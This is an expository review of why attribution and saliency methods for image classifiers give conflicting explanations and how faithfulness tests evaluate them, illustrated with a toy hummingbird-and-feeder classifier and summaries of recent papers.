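*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found that Grad-CAM maps of the same image from different network architectures had low to moderate correlations on average. This is not disagreement between explanations, because the networks may have used different parts of the image. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that the same method can give conflicting explanations of a single prediction when its settings change, so even two LIME maps of that prediction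 can conflict.

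## Why do explanations of the same prediction disagree?

Explanations can conflict even when a classifier is simple enough to work through by hand and every method runs correctly. Consider a toy classifier that computes a "hummingbird" score from an object cue *a*, the bird, and a background cue *b*, a feeder. Each cue ranges from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible):

$$f(a,b)=\min(1,\ a+0.5b)$$

The bird adds 1 to the score and the feeder adds 0.5, up to a maximum of 1. A picture with both cues, written (1, 1), therefore scores 1, the same as a picture with only the bird. A picture with only the feeder scores 0.5, and a picture with neither cue scores 0.

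### One prediction, five explanations

The table shows how much credit each cue gets for the score of the picture (1, 1). In every row except the last, the baseline is (0, 0), with both cues missing.

| Method | Bird | Feeder | What the values measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | Change in the score for a tiny change in one cue |
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0 | Fall in the score when one cue disappears |
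| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | Share of the rise when both cues fade in together |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.25 | Average gain from adding a cue, over both orders |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | Share of the rise when the bird fades into a picture that already shows the feeder |

At (1, 1), the sum a + 0.5b is 1.5, well above the cap, so making either cue slightly fainter doesn't change the score, and both gradients are zero. Occlusion removes a cue entirely, and the score falls to 0.5 without the bird but stays at 1 without the feeder.

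Integrated Gradients moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along the points (α, α), where the sum, bird + 0.5 × feeder, is 1.5α. The score reaches its cap of 1 at α = 2/3. Before that, the slopes are 1 for the bird and 0.5 for the feeder. After it, both are 0. Averaged over the whole path, this gives attributions of 2/3 for the bird and 1/3 for the feeder. If the baseline already contains the feeder, the score starts at 0.5 and reaches the cap when the bird is half visible. The bird's attribution is then 0.5, and the feeder's is 0 because the feeder doesn't change along the path.

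The Shapley value averages what the bird or the feeder adds over both possible orders. The bird adds 1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its value is 0.75. The feeder adds 0.5 if first and 0 if second, so its value is 0.25.

All of these values are correct, but they measure different things. Occlusion correctly shows that this prediction didn't need the feeder, but its value of zero is misleading if someone wants to know whether the classifier has learned to use feeders at all. If another class always scored 0.4, for example, the classifier would label a feeder with no bird "hummingbird", and the occlusion result for (1, 1) doesn't show this.

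For that wrong prediction, at (0, 1), the methods mostly agree. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give the bird 0 and the feeder 0.5. Only the plain gradient differs, giving the bird 1 and the feeder 0.5, because it measures how much the score would rise if a trace of a bird appeared. The conflict at (1, 1) comes from the cap, which makes the effect of one cue depend on the other. An error with one sufficient cue may therefore be easier to explain than a prediction with several, although a toy classifier can't show how often real errors have only one.

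### One class, a contrast or a group

Explanations can also disagree because people ask different questions without noticing. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts heat maps by whether they explain a class by itself ("Why husky?") or in contrast to another ("Why husky and not Shih-tzu?"), and by whether they concern a single class or a group ("Why dog?"). A map that highlights fur texture may help explain why a classifier chose one breed over another but may be irrelevant to why it chose a dog over a cat.

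The toy classifier shows how much a contrast can change a map. Suppose a rival class also benefits from the feeder, with a score of 0.5b. In the picture (1, 1), "hummingbird" leads by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Removing the bird reduces the lead to 0, and removing the feeder increases it to 1. Occlusion therefore gives the feeder 0 for the "hummingbird" score but −0.5 for the lead.

Grouping classes has a similar effect. If the score for "dog" is the total probability of all the breeds, a fur pattern that moves 0.3 of the probability from "malamute" to "husky" matters a great deal for "husky" but doesn't change the score for "dog".

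### Neighbourhoods and baselines

Even when two methods explain the same output, they may summarise the classifier's behaviour over different sets of pictures. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods all fit a simple linear model *g* to the classifier *f* around the picture x₀:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\ \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

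Here ξ is a random change to the picture, and ℓ measures the mismatch between *f* and *g* on the changed picture. The weights of the best-fitting *g* are the explanation. The methods differ in the changes they use, which define the neighbourhood, and in whether *g* must match the classifier's scores or its slopes.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the picture and matches the slopes of the classifier's score. Plain gradients are the limit as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients scales the whole picture by a random factor between 0 and 1, and gradient times input is the limit as that factor approaches 1. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion hide parts of the picture and match the classifier's scores.

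Changing the neighbourhood can make one method give the same values as another. In the toy classifier, if LIME gives equal weight to all four combinations of visible and hidden cues, it gives 0.75 and 0.25, the same as the Shapley values. If LIME ignores the combination with both cues hidden, because that combination is furthest from the original, it gives 0.5 and 0, the same as occlusion. SmoothGrad gives both cues values near zero when the noise is weak. With a noise strength of 0.5, more of the noisy copies fall below the cap and the values rise to about 0.19 and 0.09.

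Han and colleagues also proved a "no-free-lunch" theorem. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least *d*. The explanation is itself a linear model, so it must be wrong by at least *d* on some input, and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input.

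For the toy classifier, *d* is 1/6 if the linear model may include a constant. As both cues fade in together, the score is 0 at the start, 1 two thirds of the way through, and 1 at the end. Any straight line misses at least one of these scores by at least 1/6. An explanation can have a much larger error than this minimum. For example, the plain gradient at (1, 1) corresponds to a model that predicts 1 everywhere, which is exact near the picture but wrong by 1 at the baseline.

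In tests on two datasets, one of national life expectancy and one of credit applications, the best methods depended on how the researchers changed the data. Methods that hide or scale features were best at identifying unimportant features when the researchers set those features to zero. SmoothGrad and plain gradients were best when the researchers added noise instead. The tests did not include images, but the theorem doesn't depend on the type of data.

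Some methods disagree even about a linear classifier, where no approximation is needed. Suppose a score is 3 times one pixel plus 2 times another, and the pixels have values of 0.2 and 0.9. The gradients are 3 and 2, so the first pixel ranks higher. Gradient times input gives 0.6 and 1.8, so the second pixel ranks higher. Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the weights, which for continuous inputs such as pixels favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad. This makes sense for predicting how a further change in a pixel would affect the score. But someone who wants to know what each pixel added to the score needs the products, so the recommendation doesn't settle which explanation to use for an error.

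The framework doesn't cover Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or DeepLIFT, so it can explain why LIME and SmoothGrad disagree, but not why LIME and Grad-CAM do.

Baselines are a related source of disagreement, and they matter even in methods that don't mention one. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, compare an explanation without a baseline to a car's speed with no reference point. They add that a network still produces class scores for a black picture. If the black picture scores 3 for "hummingbird" and the real picture scores 10, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline divides up only the difference of 7, so its map doesn't explain the full score of 10.

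Cui and Fan argue for an all-zero picture as the standard baseline because people implicitly describe pictures relative to black. A shared baseline would make maps easier to compare, but black parts of a picture would still get no credit. In the toy classifier, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 1) removes all of the feeder's credit, and each result is accurate for its own baseline.

### Redundant cues

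Cues that can replace each other cause some of the sharpest disagreements. If either of two feeders alone can raise the score to its maximum of 1, plain gradients and occlusion assign 0 to each feeder, while Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value assign 0.5 to each.

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) distinguishes between minimal and maximal sets of relevant inputs. A minimal set contains just enough information to determine the class, and there may be several. The maximal set contains every input that carries relevant information. For the two feeders, each one alone is a minimal set, and the maximal set contains both. People who use heat maps rarely specify which kind of set they expect the bright areas to show.

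The researchers trained networks on artificial data in which the class follows from logical rules, such as "and" and "or", so they could list the inputs that determine each answer. They also included inputs that carry no information about the class. None of the methods they tested captured all the necessary information in every scenario, and many gave the irrelevant inputs scores that were above zero or varied widely. It is hard to defend those scores by saying that the methods measure something different. The rules are much simpler than anything in a photograph, though, so the results don't show how often this happens with images.

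Part of the problem is that one score per input can't express how inputs combine. If the class needs both cues, each gets a Shapley value of 0.5, exactly as when either cue is enough. The two cases differ in their interaction:

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

This value is 1 when both cues are necessary and −1 when either is sufficient. For the toy classifier it is −0.5, so the bird and the feeder partly substitute for each other. Schwenke and Atzmueller found that scores for pairs of inputs helped distinguish these logical relations. The difference matters when investigating an error, because removing one cue changes the score if both are necessary but not if they are interchangeable.

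### Different procedures under one name

Researchers may also use the same name for different calculations. Vision transformers don't have the kind of channel grids that Grad-CAM was designed for, so anyone applying the method to one must choose which internal values to use instead.

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang et al., 2026) describes six places in each transformer block where these values can be taken, including the tokens before attention, the attention weights and the block's output. The user must also choose a layer and decide whether to weight the channels by the gradient at the class token or by the average gradient over the patches. For the 12 layers of ViT-B/16, these choices alone give 12 × 6 × 2 = 144 possible maps.

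The researchers computed many of these maps for one photograph of a terrier that the network had classified correctly. Some were bright on the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer. Some maps from the last layer were nearly blank because the classifier uses only the class token, so the patch tokens at that layer don't affect the score and their gradients are zero. One photograph doesn't show how common each pattern is, but it does show that "Grad-CAM on a ViT" can refer to several different explanations.

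Few papers supply the missing details. Wall and colleagues searched several major computer vision and machine learning venues for studies from 2021 onwards and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers.

| How the study supported its use of the method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Cited only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Justified the adaptation or cited earlier work on transformers for it | 26 |
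| Cited a suitable adaptation without saying that it used it | 18 |
| Cited only a software library | 17 |
| Cited nothing | 13 |

When two studies report conflicting maps but not the settings used to make them, differences in those settings may explain the entire conflict. Because researchers can choose the settings, they can also easily publish the map that looks most convincing, even unintentionally. When they are explaining an error, this could favour whichever cause they already suspected.

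### Inverted maps in accurate models

Patch decoding, another way to explain a transformer, treats each patch as if it were the whole picture. The user applies the final layer to every patch token, not just the class token, and displays the scores as a map. For image-text models such as CLIP, the user compares each patch with a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". The method is popular partly because it needs no gradients.

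Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, checked whether these maps are brighter on the object than on the background. They called a model aligned if the share of pictures for which this was true was at least two thirds, and inverted if it was less than one third. Most ordinary classifiers were aligned, many with shares above 97%. Four were inverted even though they classified accurately, and the lowest share among them was 1.4%. All the image-text models were inverted, with shares between 1.5% and 22.5%.

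Schaffer and colleagues proved that a patch map's direction can be unrelated to what the model uses, so someone who saw an inverted map of a wrong prediction could easily blame the background by mistake. For a simple classification task, they constructed a small transformer that produces the same optimal class scores with many different settings of its weights. Its patch maps are aligned on average for some settings and inverted for others, and they fade to nothing as one of the weights grows very large.

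A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let *e* be the evidence for a class in one patch, and let *T* be the total evidence in the picture. Suppose the class token carries αT, where α is a fixed number, and the final layer divides by α. The class score is then *T*, whatever α is. A patch token carries the same αT plus its own evidence *e*, so its decoded score is

$$\frac{\alpha T + e}{\alpha} = T + \frac{e}{\alpha}$$

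Suppose T = 10, an object patch has e = 4, and a background patch has e = 1. If α is 1, their decoded scores are 14 and 11, so the object is brighter in the map. If α is −1, the scores are 6 and 9, so the background is brighter. If α is 100, the scores are 10.04 and 10.01, and the map is almost flat. The network classifies identically in all three cases, so training on the class score alone does not favor any of the three values of α.

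In experiments with artificial pictures, networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights sometimes produced opposite kinds of map. The direction can also vary within one model. In the second-to-last layer of a large DINOv2 classifier, maps of animals tended to be inverted, while maps of other objects showed no clear direction.

These results apply only to patch decoding. Schaffer and colleagues did not test gradient-based methods, and their definition of alignment compares a map with the object's outline, not with what the classifier used. A classifier that does rely on backgrounds might also produce a map with bright background patches. The proof shows that such patches are not enough to conclude that the classifier relies on backgrounds.

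### When correct attributions don't reveal behaviour

Suppose two methods do explain the same output with the same baseline, and both calculate their values exactly. The values may still fail to show how the classifier would respond to a change in the picture. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for a family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Their theorem concerns methods with two properties:

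- **Complete:** as described earlier for Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to the change in the output from the baseline.
- **Linear:** if the classifier just adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole classifier.

Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a network shows when one feature changes by up to δ from its current value. For example, the output might rise or fall, or it might respond or stay constant. The user has to decide from the attribution scores alone. Call the behaviours A and B. Specificity is the guaranteed probability of choosing A whenever A is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of choosing B whenever B is true. For every complete and linear method, and every rule for reading its scores,

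$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes that the user asks about, as a black baseline usually does. Second, the possible networks must be varied enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption because they are piecewise linear functions.

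The proof works by changing the network outside the range the user asks about. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the baseline is black (0), and the user wants to know how the output changes between 0.7 and 0.9. Network A's output rises over this range and network B's falls, but both output 1 at 0.8. If neither network depends on any other pixel, linearity and completeness fix the pixel's score as the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. Both networks can be changed below 0.7 so that they also output 1 for black, which gives the pixel a score of 0 in both. If they are changed to output 0.4 for black instead, the score is 0.6 in both. In either case, the user can't tell from the score whether the output rises or falls near 0.8.

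A score of zero is particularly easy to misread, because a cue with that score can still affect the prediction. Suppose a cue raises a class score by 2 when a second cue is hidden and lowers it by 2 when the second cue is visible. The first cue's Shapley value is 0, yet removing it from the full image raises the class score by 2. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trials' results.

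The theorem is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that Integrated Gradients or SHAP gives useless answers for every trained network, because training may favour networks for which the scores are informative. It also leaves several ways out:

- For a linear classifier, attributions do reveal the behaviour.
- For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output responds. The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.
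- Knowledge that rules out the misleading networks can make complete and linear methods informative.
- Running the network on altered pictures observes its behaviour directly.

The researchers trained networks on three sets of small images and used explanation methods to predict how the output would respond when they changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to random guessing. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.

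The image results are discouraging, but the experiments covered only single pixels, so they don't show that heat maps fail to identify the causes of errors. A modest change to one pixel seldom matters much in a photograph, and an investigator usually wants to know the effect of a whole object or background. The theorem, unlike the experiments, extends to groups of features.

### What an explanation rules out

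In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask the more basic question of whether an explanation adds anything to the prediction. They consider all the functions a classifier might be computing, given what the user already knows. Seeing the prediction for one input narrows this set, and seeing the explanation may narrow it further. They call the explanation informative if, for some random samples of other inputs, it rules out a pattern of outputs that the prediction left possible.

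Common explanations fail to meet even this minimal requirement if the possible functions are complex enough. A gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the function is differentiable, because the function could have a gradient of zero at the picture and change in any way a tiny distance away. Limiting how steep the function can be doesn't help, because the gradient could still change abruptly.

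A gradient becomes informative if there is a limit on how fast it can change. If the gradient is zero at the picture and can change by at most β per unit of distance, the output can change by at most βr²/2 within a distance *r*. With β = 2 and r = 0.1, this limit is 0.01. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees with a known maximum depth.

This is consistent with the finding by Bilodeau and colleagues that gradients work for very small changes. Without a limit on how fast the gradient changes, it may be accurate only in a region too small to contain any other input in the sample.

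If a counterfactual is the closest input to the original that gets a different label, the user learns that every closer input keeps the original label. A counterfactual image from a generative model usually isn't guaranteed to be the closest. If the classifier can be arbitrarily complex, such an image shows only that this particular image gets a different label.

Günther and colleagues proved these results for tabular data and left their consequences for images to future work. A real image classifier has finite complexity, but this helps only if the user knows a useful limit on that complexity. The researchers note that heat maps from networks trained to resist small changes to the input tend to be easier to interpret than those from ordinary networks, which fits their theory but doesn't test it.

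### Correlated cues and retrained networks

Some disagreements blamed on explanation methods are really differences between networks. Take the toy classifier and a second one with the weights swapped:

$$f_1=\min(1,\ a+0.5b), \qquad f_2=\min(1,\ 0.5a+b)$$

If birds and feeders are equally visible in every training picture, *a* always equals *b* and both classifiers output min(1, 1.5a), so we can't tell them apart using the training data. Yet for the picture (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives the bird 2/3 and the feeder 1/3 in the first classifier, and the reverse in the second.

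*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) generalizes this situation into a theorem about three properties of feature-importance rankings. A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training could produce, and complete if it ranks every pair of features without ties. "Complete" here does not mean that attribution scores add up to a total.

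The theorem is that no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful if two possible models give a pair of features opposite orders. A complete ranking must put either the bird or the feeder first. If it is also stable, it uses the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model with the opposite order. The researchers also checked the proof by computer.

Explanations of the same prediction are likely to disagree when two features are correlated, because a model can often use either one. In a survey of 77 public datasets, feature rankings were unstable in 68%. The survey is weak evidence of how often this happens with photographs, where the features are pixels, regions or concepts.

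The theorem also doesn't explain why LIME and Integrated Gradients disagree about a single trained network. That network may use the feeder more than the bird, and a faithful explanation can show this. The problem arises when someone concludes from that network that any network trained on the same pictures would learn the same thing.

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits the conclusions people can draw from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues incorrectly describe it as a proof that the two properties can't coexist, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both.

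### Failed methods or different questions?

One view is that when explanations conflict, at least some of the methods must have failed. Cui and Fan lean towards this view, arguing that neglected baselines have led to incorrect methods as well as careless readings. Han and colleagues argue the opposite, that two explanations can disagree even when each is accurate in its own neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues likewise attribute the disagreement to the attempt to describe a complex function with one local explanation, not to bad algorithms.

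We can decide between these views in a particular case by comparing each value with the quantity it is supposed to measure. The values in the first table all match. Maps for different classes or baselines also match, if the user knows which class and baseline each map refers to. Choosing one of these explanations means choosing which question to answer, and showing that its values are accurate doesn't make the others wrong.

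Other values do not match what they are taken to measure. In the toy classifier, gradient times input gives the bird a score of 0, which is wrong as an estimate of how much the classifier's score would fall without the bird. The true fall is 0.5. Integrated Gradients can also be wrong if a program uses too few steps. With slopes measured only at α = 0.5 and α = 1, the bird gets 0.5 and the feeder 0.25, which add up to 0.75 instead of 1. Guided backpropagation does not explain a class choice when its maps barely respond to the layers that determine the class. Patch decoding for CLIP is misleading if the user takes brightness as a measure of what supported the prediction.

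People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct calculation. An exact Shapley value of zero doesn't mean that a cue had no effect, and an exact occlusion score of zero doesn't mean that the classifier never uses it. Two people who make these mistakes could contradict each other about the cause of an error, even if both of their maps are accurate.

Neither view can be applied to a Grad-CAM map from a transformer until the researchers specify the layer, internal values and weighting they used. Without those details, nobody can say what the map was supposed to measure, so nobody can check whether it did.

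## Can a test show which of two conflicting explanations is right?

Anyone can check an explanation of the toy classifier by hand. For a trained network, nobody knows what the correct map looks like, except in experiments where researchers planted the fault themselves. Researchers therefore check whether a map has a property that a faithful map should have, such as changing when the network changes. These tests are not conclusive, because a faithful map can sometimes fail them and an unfaithful one can pass.

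### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a map can help to debug a network only if it depends on what the network has learned. Their first test destroys that learning in steps:

1. Compute a map for a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
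3. Move down the network, randomising one more layer each time, until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of all the training pictures and trained a copy of the network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The copy can do this only by memorising the pictures, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. A map that explains how the original network connects pictures to labels should therefore look different for the copy.

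Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. The maps from the two failing methods hardly changed even when every layer of the network was random. Guided backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

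The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the absolute scores still ranked the pixels in a similar order. When the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply gradients by values from the picture, so the picture remains visible in the map whatever the gradients are. Grad-CAM's pass isn't clear-cut either, because on ImageNet the structural similarity (SSIM) between its randomised and original maps stayed about as high as it did for guided backpropagation.

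Newer methods can fail too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces a variant of LRP called SplitLRP and tests it by randomising the last three layers of a VGG16 network. The rank correlation between the maps made before and after randomisation was about 1.00, while plain gradients scored no more than 0.42 on any of the similarity measures.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the outcome depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. An untrained network may already respond to its strokes, and the correct map for the trained network also highlights them. The two maps would then be similar even if the method were perfectly faithful.

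Researchers designed tasks where the correct map should differ from an untrained network's map. In one task, each picture put two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The photographs came from two groups of classes, and only the one from the first group determined the label. In their examples, plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the network trained on this task but both photographs for an untrained network, so guided backpropagation passed the test.

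This shows that guided backpropagation's maps can depend on the network, but it doesn't resolve all doubts about the method. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that differed as a whole, so the maps may have changed because of the lower layers. Unlike Adebayo and colleagues, they didn't test whether the maps change when only the top layers do.

Passing both tests proves very little. A program that used a network's weights to generate random noise would pass them without explaining anything, because its map would change completely whenever the weights changed. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, therefore treat a failed check as a sign of a problem but don't consider a pass enough reason to trust an explanation.

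### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion tests, which Petsiuk and colleagues popularised in 2018, check whether the pixels that a map ranks highest affect the prediction. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores, starting with the highest, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The insertion test starts from an empty or heavily blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order. If p_k is the probability after *k* of *n* steps, the area under the curve is

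$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

If a map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly during deletion, giving a small area under the curve, and rise quickly during insertion, giving a large one.

Suppose the picture of bees on a feeder has four regions, and the network gives "hummingbird" a probability of 0.9. Map A ranks the regions in the order feeder, bees, foliage, sky. Map B puts the bees first and the feeder second.

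| Test | Map | Start | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Deletion | B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Insertion | A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| Insertion | B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.51 |

Map A does better on both tests because the feeder matters more than the bees. The tests use only the order of the regions, so a map that gave the feeder 51 and the bees 50 would do as well as one that gave them 90 and 5.

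Redundant cues make the deletion test unreliable, as they do occlusion, because removing one of two interchangeable feeders leaves the probability unchanged. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) identifies this problem in aerial photographs, where a class such as forest can cover most of the picture and any part of it can substitute for the rest.

Occlusion and similar methods share a more general problem. A picture with missing pixels is unlike the training data, so the probability may fall because of the damage itself. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, removed random pixels from photographs and found that the network sometimes changed its prediction even though most of the content was still visible. In their experiments, deletion often barely separated real maps from random ones.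 It also ranked SmoothGrad first for convolutional networks, perhaps because removing its scattered pixels disrupts the picture more than removing one compact region.

The choice of fill also strongly affects how methods rank, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows. For example, a black fill can't remove a black feeder, so a correct map gets a poor score.

### Retraining and better filling

The ROAR test (remove and retrain), by Hooker and colleagues, computes a map for every picture, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a fixed value, and trains a new network on the altered pictures, so that the network is tested on the same kind of damage it was trained on. If accuracy drops sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the new network couldn't replace. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) note in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that several methods did barely better than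 random rankings on this test.

Retraining makes masked pictures familiar to the network, but the test no longer examines the original network. Suppose the original network recognised hummingbirds by their feeders, and a faithful map led the test to remove every feeder. The new network could learn to recognise the birds and keep its accuracy, so the map would look wrong. The mask can also reveal the class. If a map traces a bird exactly and the test paints that area grey, the new network can learn to recognise the grey bird shape. ROAR also gives one result for a method over a whole dataset, so it can't settle a dispute about a single picture.

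ROAD (remove and debias) saves computation by testing the original network instead of retraining it. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which hides the outline of the mask better than a uniform colour does. If the neighbours have brightness values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 and equal weights, the new pixel gets about 0.3. ROAD then measures the network's accuracy as more pixels are removed.

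But averaging can restore what the test was supposed to remove. When a map marks scattered dots on a feeder, the neighbouring pixels also belong to the feeder, so the filled picture still shows it. When a map marks the whole feeder, averaging produces a large smooth patch, which may again be unfamiliar to the network. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) add in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* that users have to tune the amount of noise carefully for each network.

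Cohen and colleagues do the filling with the image generator Stable Diffusion, which redraws the highest-ranked patches as the network's second choice of class. A map scores only if the network then predicts that class, which rules out arbitrary changes caused by damage to the picture. The score also depends on how closely the map of the redrawn picture matches the area that changed. To compare tests, the researchers scaled each test's results so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 1, then measured the gap between the score of random maps and the average score of real ones.

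| Way of removing pixels | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blurring | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Redrawing | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Redrawing separated real from random maps best on the three convolutional networks, and blurring was slightly better on the transformer. A wide separation shows that a test can detect useless maps, but not that it ranks useful ones correctly. In a small study, 22 people mostly preferred the maps that the redrawing test ranked higher, which is evidence about plausibility more than faithfulness. The test works only for classes that the generator can draw, which were 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for ResNet-50 and VGG.

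### Overlap with object outlines

Localization tests compare a map with an outline or box that a person has drawn around the object. The pointing game checks whether the map's brightest pixel lies inside the outline or box. The energy-based version measures the share of the map's total score that falls inside.

These tests assume that the network used the object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a faithful map gets a low score if the classifier relies on the surroundings. Suppose a faithful map of the "hummingbird" error puts 80% of its total on the feeder and 20% on the bees, while an unfaithful map puts everything on the bees. If the test outlines the bees, the labelled object, the faithful map scores 0.2 and the unfaithful one 1.0. An investigator who used this test to choose a map would discard the one that revealed the spurious cue.

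The scores can also be misleading when the network does use the object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The boxes were so large that a random point landed inside one about 60% of the time. On a Swin transformer, Grad-CAM got a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game, but only 51% of the total score in its map lay within the object's exact outline, compared with 18% for a random map. No method checked against exact outlines exceeded 60% on any network.

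Fresz and colleagues use a different approximation of the right answer. They build a mosaic of four training pictures, two from the target class and two from other classes, and measure how much of the map's positive score falls on the two target pictures. Precision, for example, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{positive score on target pictures}}{\text{positive score on the whole mosaic}}$$

A map that highlights every edge would score about 0.5. The background inside a target picture counts as correct, so a method doesn't lose points for revealing that the network relied on it. The test still depends on the assumption that evidence for a class comes from pictures of that class. If one of the other pictures shows a feeder, a faithful map for "hummingbird" would highlight it and lose points.

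### A useless map with a nearly perfect score

Average drop is a common test that multiplies the picture by its map, so that bright areas stay visible and dark ones turn black, and measures how much confidence the network loses. If *y* is the confidence for the original picture and *o* the confidence for the masked one, the drop for that picture is

$$\frac{\max(0,\ y-o)}{y}$$

A small drop in confidence is supposed to show that the map kept the evidence the classifier used. A related test, average increase, measures how often the classifier is more confident about the masked picture than about the original.

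*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) exposed the flaw in both tests with a deliberately meaningless method called Fake-CAM. Its map gives every position the same value except the top left corner, which gets zero. Multiplying a picture by this map barely changes it, so the average drop is close to zero. The corner seldom contains the object, and removing the corner often raises the confidence by a tiny amount, so the average increase is usually very high. Fake-CAM gets almost ideal scores on both tests even though its map is the same for every picture and class.

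One remedy is to reward small maps. A score called ADCC combines average drop with measures of complexity and coherency, which is how stable a map is when the method runs again on the masked picture. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) found that simple artificial maps can still do well on both average drop and complexity. Researchers often choose or tune methods by their scores, but a method can improve on such a test without becoming more faithful.

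### Tests that rank methods differently

Several tests would solve the problem if they agreed. Klein and colleagues applied 20 tests to 17 explanation methods, using photographs, medical scans and other data. The table shows how five of the methods ranked on pictures, where 1 is the best of 17. Region perturbation replaces square patches, and superpixel removal replaces patches that follow the content of the picture.

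| Method | Region perturbation | Superpixel removal | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 8 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 12 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| LIME | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 | 10 |
| Relevance propagation for transformers | 1 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

All five tests are meant to measure faithfulness. LIME did badly on most of them with the settings in this study, which divided pictures into a fixed grid instead of superpixels. But region perturbation and insertion give opposite answers about whether to trust occlusion or Integrated Gradients.

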